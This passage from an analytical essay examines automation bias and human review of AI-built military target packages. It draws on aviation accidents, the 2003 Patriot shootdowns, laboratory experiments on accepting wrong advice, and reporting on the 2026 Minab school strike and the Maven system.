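The crew came close to undoing the change by accident. NTSB slides describe an informal practice of switching both pilots' flight directors off and on again. With the autopilot off, having both off at once would have made the automatic throttle control the speed again, but on this flight they were never off together.

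At about 500 feet, the plane was descending at 1,200 feet a minute with its throttles still at idle. Nobody made the callout due at that height. At 90 feet, when the airspeed had dropped to 110 knots, the pilot who was supposed to be monitoring said "speed" and added power. A plane descending at 1,200 feet a minute covers 500 feet in 25 seconds and 90 feet in less than five.

The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off the speed control, monitoring the airspeed poorly and abandoning the landing too late. It also listed the complexity of the automatic systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them as contributing factors. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana went further and argued that the throttle should have kept the plane at a safe speed even in hold mode. Asiana had an interest in blaming the design, but the board's finding partly supports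 its argument.

A bad manual could have led the pilot to expect the throttle to maintain the speed, even if he was paying full attention. But it cannot explain why three pilots did not act on a correct airspeed reading in front of them until it was too late. Lost awareness describes that lapse much better than it describes the start of the Air France accident. The cause of the lapse is still uncertain. The pilots may have become complacent and stopped checking the speed because the throttle had always maintained it. Or a difficult approach may have left them too little attention, as hand-flying apparently did for the pilots in Ephrath and Young's simulator.

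Agents that build target packages could create the same kind of misunderstanding. An analyst might correct a warehouse's coordinates by hand and rely on the software to repeat its search for civilians nearby, without knowing that her edit stops it from doing so.

### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the launch, but in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the mission of intercepting ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

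Early on March 23, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft electronically to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which identifies faults almost everywhere else:

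- The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio.
- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have.
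- The crew had trained on general threats and not on recognizing false alarms.

This crew correctly read a screen that showed the wrong classification for the plane, and they lacked the wider picture that might have corrected it. They had not lost track of the situation in the way the Asiana pilots had. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. But waiting might have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

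After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready.

About ten days after the first shootdown, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had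 hit an aircraft.

He writes that the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. If he had forgotten, he was out of the loop in the strict sense. If nobody had told him, the fault lay in communication. The precaution also misled him, because an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. A command that adds an approval step to slow its agents down could make the same mistake if an officer approves the warehouse thinking she is only sending it forward for discussion.

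### Whether better training would have helped

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate after a general wrote about "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the Patriot system naively. After the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut training and used less experienced crews. It taught them set drills to qualify them for duty quickly, and gave them little practice in deciding when the computer might be wrong. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if somebody has the authority to stop it.

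The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, similarly found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but not when many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also reported a lack of "situational awareness", by which it meant that air defense systems were not sharing data. Operators therefore lacked information that they could not have gotten by watching their own screens more closely.

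*Machine Failing* (2024) expresses more doubt about training. It argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer, and blames a procurement process that tested the system with its users only when it was too late to change the design. This is mostly convincing for the Tornado, because the crew had made the one identification check available to them and only a readiness to wait could have saved the plane. Training was more likely to matter for the F/A-18, because the officer needed to know only how his own batteries were set. Hawley also criticizes the procurement process, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

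The Army changed its training afterward, and instructors now show trainees how to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that crews were still making similar errors in tests whenever events did not follow the script.

An analyst reviewing an agent-built package has some of the same disadvantages as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. She can refuse to approve the target, but she has little basis for refusing if the package is her only source of information. However, she usually has far more than a minute to decide, and can use that time to open the sources or call someone.

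### What investigators see in hindsight

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because it decided that he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch and had not done so. Hawley called this hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by an outcome the person could not yet know. The board already knew that the track was false, so it could pick out the evidence that pointed to this.

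Hawley's own account needs some of the same caution. He says he warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, and that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him it had predicted everything. A warning written before the event is much stronger evidence than an explanation written afterward, but the public version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), came out two years after the shootdowns, so outsiders cannot easily check what the original predicted. Hawley also says his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make, but very weak at predicting when or how many.

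BEA had a better safeguard against hindsight. Its investigators asked whether a different crew would have reacted the same way, and compared Air France 447 with 17 other flights that had met similar conditions. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyze. They rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many doubted the stall warning. So the confusion was common, but it did not usually lead to a crash. The long climb with the nose held up seems to have set Air France 447 apart, and the investigators could not fully explain it.

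### The numbers that accident reports leave out

The three cases show that experienced crews can misunderstand automation in real work, with lives at stake. Estimating how often this happens requires also counting the occasions when it could have happened but did not. The Patriot figures show that the estimated rate depends heavily on what is counted.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
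| When a Patriot battery engaged a target, how often was it a friendly aircraft? | 2 of 11 engagements | 18 percent |
| How often did a friendly flight end in a Patriot shootdown? | 2 of about 41,000 flights | 1 in 20,500 |

Both answers are correct. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent for the first because it also counts an incident in which an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery that had not fired. The Defense Science Board pointed out that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. With that many friendly flights, even a very reliable system will sometimes fire at a friendly aircraft.

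The same arithmetic applies to agents that search for targets. Suppose they screen 10,000 buildings, of which 20 are repair sites. They find all 20 but also wrongly pick one in a thousand of the others. That adds about ten wrong buildings, so about a third of the packages that reach the analyst are wrong, although the agents classified 99.9 percent of the buildings correctly.

Neither Patriot figure measures how well the crews supervised the system, because neither includes the false tracks they recognized and rejected. Their supervision was excellent if they stopped 500 mistaken engagements and missed two, but a formality if they stopped none. For the 1991 war, Hawley can offer only anecdotes about close calls.

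Accident reports also cannot show what people would have done without the automation. Nobody could have run a fair comparison for Patriot's main job, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast to do by hand. The Defense Science Board found that the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Any judgment of the automation has to count both the people those interceptions may have saved and the three airmen who died.

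### Why airline accidents became rarer

Airlines have far fewer fatal accidents per flight than they did in the 1960s, and over the same decades they automated much of the work of flying. Christopher Hart, acting chairman of the safety board, said that the Asiana crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. He added that "automation has made aviation safer," in the same statement, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

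The fall in accident rates is strong evidence that lost awareness has not canceled out the gains. It does not prove him right by itself, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved. The fall also fits the lumberjack effect, in which automation improves ordinary work but makes rare failures worse.

Accidents involving confusion about automation, like Asiana 214, can become a larger share of the total while flying gets safer. If an industry has 100 accidents and five involve such confusion, those five make up 5 percent. If better equipment later prevents 80 of the others, the same five make up 25 percent, although no more crews are confused than before.

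Airlines also had an advantage that targeting commands may lack, because a missing airliner is impossible to overlook and investigators usually find out why it crashed. Repairs can still come too late. Air France had begun replacing the type of probe that froze on flight 447, but it modified its first aircraft on May 30, 2009, the day before that flight took off. The military had a longer warning about its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

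A strike on the wrong warehouse may not leave such clear evidence, especially if nobody visits the site afterward. To learn whether its reviewers were getting better or worse, a command would have to independently check a sample of approved packages, including those that seemed to go well, and record every faulty package that reviewers sent back.

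## Experiments on people who judge a finished assessment

Until a command checks such a sample, it can only estimate from experiments how well its reviewers will do. Most of the experiments so far studied people watching an ongoing process, which is different from reviewing a finished package on the warehouse.

A pilot supervising an autopilot follows one flight, so what she noticed ten minutes ago still helps her. A reviewer moves between separate targets, such as a warehouse and then a radar site somewhere else. A lapse of attention on one package doesn't leave her confused about the next, but she has to learn a new set of facts each time.

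A pilot can usually see or hear that an autopilot has failed, because it disconnects, an alarm sounds or the aircraft drifts off its path. When AI agents pick the wrong building, the review package has the same fields as a correct one and reads just as smoothly, however long the reviewer looks at it.

The reviewer accepts the package or sends it back. She doesn't have to take over the work, and she can send a package back without knowing how to build a better one. Many laboratory experiments measured how well people work by hand after automation fails, but how often people accept a wrong answer matters more to a command that uses reviewers.

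People tend to become more careful after they see a machine fail, as the students in the space-capsule simulation did. The Asiana pilots learned about their airspeed within seconds of overlooking it, but a reviewer may never learn that she approved the wrong building. If she hears nothing more about the faulty package, she will remember it as fine.

The reviewer also needs different facts from a pilot, who has to know the present state of the aircraft. She mostly has to know where the evidence came from, for example that both informants' reports came from the same driver.

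In the experiments closest to package review, researchers give people a series of separate cases, each with an answer attached. They make some of the answers wrong and count how often people accept the wrong ones. None of these experiments used real target packages.

### Advice about aircraft and targets

In *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), people performing an air-defense task identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One aid identified the aircraft, another recommended what to do about it, and a third did both. All three helped when they were right, but a wrong recommendation did more harm than a wrong identification.

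A likely reason is that a person who has been told only that an aircraft is hostile still has to decide whether to fire. While deciding, she may look at the aircraft again and notice that the identification is wrong, whereas a person who has been told to fire has less reason to look.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found much the same in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their participants matched friendly units with enemy targets under time pressure, in a simplified version of a military sensor-to-shooter task. One aid organized the information about the units. Three others suggested which unit should engage which target, and differed in how much of the choice they left to the participant. The aids were right either 60 percent or 80 percent of the time. Correct suggestions made people faster, but wrong suggestions reduced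 their accuracy more than wrong information did, which fits the boundary that Onnasch and her colleagues drew between analysis and choice.

A target package contains both kinds of advice. "Guidance units are repaired here" is an identification, and the proposal to nominate the warehouse is a recommendation. If these results carry over to targeting, analysts might make better judgments if agents described a building and left them to decide whether to nominate it.

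There is some reason to doubt that these results apply to reviewers. Participants in both experiments made quick decisions, and in the sensor-to-shooter task they could check a suggestion against the display. A reviewer has more time, but checking the warehouse means reading two informant reports and comparing several images. An experiment that gave people more time and harder checks could produce different results.

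### Pilots who were shown a route

In *planning a flight*, unlike picking a target in a few seconds, people weigh uncertain evidence from several sources, and they can take their time. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared people who built a plan with people who received one. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute an aircraft around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots to a version:

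- With the first, the pilot drew a route on a map, one leg at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel and the arrival time.
- With the second, he could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits that he set, such as no more than light turbulence.
- With the third, he had the same tools, but the computer showed him a route before he had asked for one.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases, and the version they used made a clear difference in the first two.

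| Case | What the pilots chose | Drew a route | Could ask for one | Saw one unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A line of storms across the route | The computer's route, close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Storms with a way around on either side | The faster northern side | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3. Scattered, changing storms | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

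In the first case, most of the pilots who drew their own routes stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues traced this to one point on the map, where the pilot had to choose between turning toward the destination and continuing north. He had to zoom in to choose, and then he saw how close one of the two legs came to the forecast storm and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots viewed the whole route on a map of the country and thought it looked fine. The analyst who built the warehouse folder noticed the new gate in a similar way, because drawing the building's outline made her look closely at its edges.

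All the routes in that case were reasonable, so the pilots gained nothing from the extra caution. Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that caution would matter. The computer treated the forecast as certain and, when told to avoid all turbulence and rain, chose a route between two severe storms that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots who were shown this route without asking for it took it, compared with one of the ten who drew their own routes.

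This is probably the experiment's most quoted result, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. With ten pilots in each group, a difference at least as large as four pilots versus one would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). Layton and colleagues gave no significance test for it. The differences in the first two cases were statistically significant.

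Nine of the ten pilots who were shown the computer's poor route without asking for it also worked out an alternative in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them drew a western route, found moderate turbulence on the last third of it and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without considering whether it had a worse problem. One of them said afterward that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues concluded that "overreliance" was too shallow a label, since the pilots had not accepted the computer's answer blindly.

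A reviewer could make the same mistake with the warehouse. Suppose she reads in the agents' log that they also considered the ice factory. She finds that its doors are too low for the trucks and accepts the warehouse, without asking how old the image of the trucks is.

### Thousands of people and one aircraft at a time

Ten pilots per group are too few to give a reliable error rate. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wings and tail to judge whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After answering, they usually received advice from a "team member" and could change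 their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They also randomized whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the trials with advice, and did so more often when the picture was harder and when the adviser was described as well tested.

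Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after the algorithm's advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those somewhat higher up and 16 percent for those at the top. People who got every practice picture right later changed 18 percent of their answers on the algorithm's advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

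Changing an answer isn't an error in itself, because the advice was often correct. Most participants could also hardly do the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well trained.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 members of the public in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the algorithm's advice against a printed guide, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

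(Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent. Those are shares of all the trials with an algorithm, including the ones in which its advice was correct and nobody could have been misled.)

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it didn't help the cadets here because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong.

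Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are at least as likely. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right and the civilians 52 percent, and someone who can recognize the shape of a tail does not need to rely on advice. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used a chatbot.

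Even if training was the cause, most targeting staff have not had it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought the result showed that training against automation bias could work.

The greatest difference from package review is that each participant identified the aircraft before he saw any advice. Some designers require this order to make people check the advice. A reviewer opens a folder in which the agents have already identified the building. She has no answer of her own to compare with theirs, so she may well follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did, though these two experiments cannot show how much more often.

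### Checking and remembering AI's work

Studies of office work come closer to the position of an analyst reviewing a finished package, because a language model often writes a draft before its user has formed an opinion. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who regularly used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of its use. People reported less critical thinking about a task when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. Many said their work had shifted from finding information to verifying it, as an analyst's does when agents build her packages.

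Such a survey records what people believe about their own thinking, and people who never checked a draft can't report the errors they missed. It also can't show whether trusting AI makes people think less. People may trust AI most with tasks that need little thought, in which case thinking less about them is reasonable.

Kosmyna and colleagues tested memory directly in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They had 54 people write short essays, a third of them with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third with neither. Shortly afterward, they asked each person to quote a sentence from their essay. Of the 18 who had used ChatGPT, 15 had trouble, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

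The passive-reading explanation would predict this, and the search-engine result is the most useful for targeting. People who used a search engine but chose and combined the material themselves remembered their essays as well as people who had worked alone. An analyst might therefore lose little of her knowledge if a tool finds the intercept, the informant reports and the images, as long as she still writes the folder.

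The experiment is small, though, and an essay on a general question needs no sources. Quoting a sentence from memory is also a poor test for a reviewer, who has the folder open and mainly needs to connect one document with another. Testing that skill would require planting a connection between two documents and recording who finds it.

In an online experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants checked facts with the help of AI predictions but did not write anything themselves. They put in less effort when the AI was confident. This is a sensible way to save time if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but in the warehouse folder that confidence might be misleading. Agents that count the driver's story as two independent reports would be confident without good reason, and the reviewer would put less effort into the entry that needed her attention.

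Agarwal and colleagues found that the best way to divide cases between people and the AI was to let the AI decide those in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones together with its prediction. A command in which a person has to approve every target could not let the AI decide any cases alone. It could still tell reviewers which packages the agents were unsure about, but the reviewers would then probably check the rest less carefully.

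In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of trials that came closer to the real task. In these trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software proposed courses of action to officers who manage air battles. That September, Major General Robert Claude said the software had produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He also said that not all of the software's options were viable. The Air Force later reported that in one trial, 97 percent of the best software's options were viable, compared with 48 percent of the options people produced.

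The second result is a serious point in favor of AI-built packages. If people's own work is wrong half the time, a reviewer who misses some of the machine's errors may still end up with better plans. But the Air Force chose the best of several programs for the comparison. The figures also describe only the options. They do not show how often an officer picked a bad one, which a command would need to know about its reviewers.

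### When a fresh reader does better

Most of this evidence suggests that a reviewer will miss things a builder would have noticed. But builders also make mistakes, and someone who did not build the package may be better able to see them.

In the clearest example, Layton and colleagues' second case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south around the storms, where headwinds added about eight minutes to the flight and increased fuel use by about 3 percent. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. All ten pilots who started from the computer's suggestion took the faster route. In the third case, a pilot who drew his own route went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than necessary.

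People who build an answer themselves can also reach a bad one step by step. Only one pilot chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, and he did it by picking the leg that looked best at each point. Each choice made sense, but together they took him between the two severe storms. He never went back to compare his route with a western one, and when the experimenters talked to him afterward, he said the western route was clearly better. An analyst who followed the most promising lead at each step could end up at the wrong building in the same way, and a colleague who saw only the result might immediately ask why she had dropped the ice factory.

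People also tend to stay with an answer once they have given it. The aircraft experiments allowed only two answers, and the advice was right or wrong at random, so it must have contradicted the participant's first answer about half the time. The young civilians changed their answers in 23 percent of trials and the cadets in 14 percent. The civilians therefore kept their first answer in more than half of the disagreements, and the cadets in more than two-thirds. Since half of the advice was wrong, keeping the first answer was often the right choice, but it also led participants to reject good advice.

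Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make this a much greater problem than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading. They write that they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets each saw five easy pictures and received advice from the algorithm on about 44 percent of them, which gives about 519 trials with advice, and Kahn and colleagues counted 516. They seem to have included trials in which the cadet was right from the start and the algorithm agreed, so he had nothing to change.

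Agarwal and colleagues offer better evidence of the same tendency. Their participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but overall they gave its predictions too little weight. This was mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, and less because they underestimated the AI's. A builder who has spent nine hours on a folder has even more reason to trust her own judgment.

So there is a case for having packages reviewed by people who did not build them. The case for having agents build them is weaker, because even without agents, the colleague who checks a folder and the agencies that vet it did not build it.

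A fresh reader's advantage also depends on access to information outside the assessment. The pilots could check the winds and radar for any part of the map, including parts the computer's route didn't cross, but a reviewer may have only the agents' folder. A reviewer who has publicly approved a dozen packages from the same agents may also become attached to the idea that they are reliable.

None of these experiments compared how often the builder of a folder and a new reviewer notice the same flaw in it. An experimenter could test this by having some analysts build folders from sources with a planted flaw, giving the finished folders to other analysts, and counting how often each group found the flaw. A third group could review folders built by agents that contain the same flaw, which would show whether reviewers find it more or less often when the author is an agent.

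### Fewer errors per package and more errors in all

A system that uses AI may make fewer mistakes overall even if its reviewer misses more than a builder did. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. They were right 87.2 percent of the time without AI and 96.4 percent with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. In a hundred readings, the clinicians therefore made about 13 mistakes without AI and fewer than four with it, perhaps two of which the AI had led them into.

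The number of scans does not depend on how quickly the clinicians read them, since patients do not hurt their knees more often because a hospital has bought software. The number of target packages may well grow, however, because a command with faster agents can propose more targets. The errors that get through depend on three things:

uncaught errors = packages × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a command's analysts build 200 packages by hand in a month, and 4 percent of them contain a serious error. Reviewers catch half of these errors. The command then adopts agents, which build five times as many packages at half the error rate, and reviewers now catch 30 percent of the errors. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow.

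| | Built by hand | Built by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 200 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 2% |
| Packages with an error | 8 | 20 |
| Share caught | 50% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors | 4 | 14 |
| Uncaught errors as a share of packages | 2% | 1.4% |

The number of packages with an uncaught error has more than tripled, although the command could truthfully say its packages are more reliable, because the share with such an error has fallen from 2 percent to 1.4 percent.

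If reviewers had still caught half of the errors, ten would have got through instead of 14. Weaker reviewing therefore accounts for four of the ten additional errors. The other six come from the larger number of packages, even after allowing for the agents' greater accuracy.

The two causes are hard to separate in practice because more packages leave less time for each. A team with 300 hours a month for review can spend an hour and a half on each of 200 packages, or 18 minutes on each of 1,000. In 18 minutes, an analyst might be able to read the warehouse folder, but could hardly read both informant reports in full and go through the images as well.

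The command could get back to four uncaught errors in several ways. Its reviewers could catch 80 percent of the errors, far more than they caught when people built the packages. The agents' error rate could fall from 2 percent to just under 0.6 percent. Or the command could limit itself to about 285 packages a month, which would still be more than it produced by hand.

Whether 14 errors are worse than four depends on what the command would otherwise have done. If an enemy has 1,000 missile trucks and will fire them unless somebody destroys them, 200 careful packages leave 800 trucks in action. The other 800 packages may save more people than the additional errors harm. If the command adds targets mainly because packages have become easy to make, the additional packages do much less good to weigh against the additional errors. Some errors will do no harm because vetting or legal review catches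 them or the command never carries out the strike.

The formula leaves out good packages that reviewers wrongly reject, and it gives only an average. Different analysts' errors are mostly unrelated, but agents that run on the same model may keep repeating the same error. Twenty faulty packages could all result from one error, such as counting two reports from the same driver as independent. A reviewer who noticed this in the warehouse folder could have the other 19 corrected that afternoon if she told somebody who could search for them.

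## Reports from AI-assisted targeting in wartime

Real strikes could show whether targeting staff behave like the participants in these experiments, but the evidence from strikes is much poorer. The US military used Maven Smart System in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Named officials or public bodies have stated a few facts about how its users chose targets. Most of the other information comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and some is inferred from satellite images or from what staff normally do.

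### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children.

The official account is very short. WFMD reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school was "located on an active IRGC cruise missile base", referring to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (Al-Monitor, 2026). Archived pages from the school's website suggest that it stood next to the base, not on it. In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) complained that the Pentagon was still withholding an investigation that officers had reportedly submitted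 in April. The Pentagon had not published it by late September.

Unnamed officials briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) in March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labeled the school a military target. The building had once been part of an IRGC navy base.

Several later reports make it possible to reconstruct how the record fell out of date. Torpey (2026) summarizes a long Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 袁 (2026) summarizes a CNN report in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*.

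| Date | At the site or in the records | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | Satellite images |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | Satellite images |
| 2018 | The school has painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site seems to have changed | Unnamed officials |
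| After 2019 | Staff review the site several more times but do not update the database | Unnamed officials |
| December 2025 | People are playing in the schoolyard | Satellite images |
| February 2026 | The database still lists a military site | Unnamed officials |

The analyst wrote the 2019 note in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The analyst had understood the most important fact about the building almost seven years before the strike, but the staff who assembled the strike package never received the note. Reading the database entry carefully would not have led them to it, so they were in the same position as a reviewer who has never heard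 of the ice factory. But they could have found the school elsewhere, because it had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

The later reviews are harder to explain, because the rush at the start of the war can't be the reason that staff left the record unchanged in the years before it. They may have overlooked a soccer pitch in new images, or only reread the entry, which gave them no chance of noticing one. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the list for years and what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target. The Pentagon has not publicly answered the first question. A former senior defense official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that after a building enters the database, it might go unreviewed until a strike is under consideration.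 That is hard to reconcile with reports of repeated reviews, unless those reviews were very superficial.

### Warnings on the records and silence from Maven

Two reports describe what people knew about the age of the intelligence, and they point to different failures.

In July, three unnamed sources told CNN that, for "expediency", senior commanders had bypassed warnings to re-verify old intelligence before using it. The warnings appeared on the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated intelligence on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats, and had not reached many lower-priority sites when the war began.

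If this account is right, the commanders knew that much of the intelligence was old and accepted the risk, so they had not lost track of the situation in the usual sense. But that may be all they knew, because a warning attached to a large part of a target list does not show which building has become a school. In Endsley's terms, a commander could perceive the age of a record without understanding what it meant for this site.

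In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some Maven users had expected the software to flag stale records and contradictions. According to Torpey, it isn't clear why they expected this. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

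A user who passed over the old record because Maven did not flag it would be showing automation bias. The Asiana pilots relied on their automatic throttle in a similar way. But the officials described "some users", and nobody has said publicly that the people who handled the Minab record were among them, so blaming the strike on this expectation is an inference.

Both reports could be true, since one concerns the commanders who approved the strikes and the other concerns people who worked with the software. Warnings in the databases may not have appeared in Maven, leading users to assume that a record without a warning was current. If so, a better display might have helped the users, but it would not have helped commanders who had already seen the warnings.

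The reduction from hours to minutes is just as hard to interpret, because staff could have used the saved time to open the source material or to add targets. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, left less time for additional confirmations, which suggests that staff used the saved time to add targets.

### People or software

In March, most sources blamed people for the strike on a school in Iran. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that it probably reflected a common human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. They said that analysts had missed changes in the images and either overlooked public information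 about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

Albergotti added that AI would be unlikely to make this error because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may well be true of a system that searches the internet, but according to the later account, Maven used the military's own record unchanged and recommended the site.

By September, officials involved in the review were listing overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. This contradicts the March accounts less than it seems to. As the March sources had said, analysts created the record and left it uncorrected. The September officials were explaining why nobody caught the mistake before the strike.

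Palantir denies any fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. Palantir has an interest in denying fault, just as officers have an interest in blaming a product. But the denial could be accurate and users could still have relied on Maven too much, just as Boeing's automatic throttle did what its designers intended in the San Francisco crash.

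Accounts also differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither suggests that Claude wrote the Minab record, so the case is not an example of a package built by AI agents. It resembles one because the staff of 2026 had received a finished description of a building from somebody else.

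Accounts of how closely those staff looked at it are mostly inference. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would have gone over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they were describing normal practice, not an observed review. They also pointed out that a reviewer who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the record. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

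### Too few people to look

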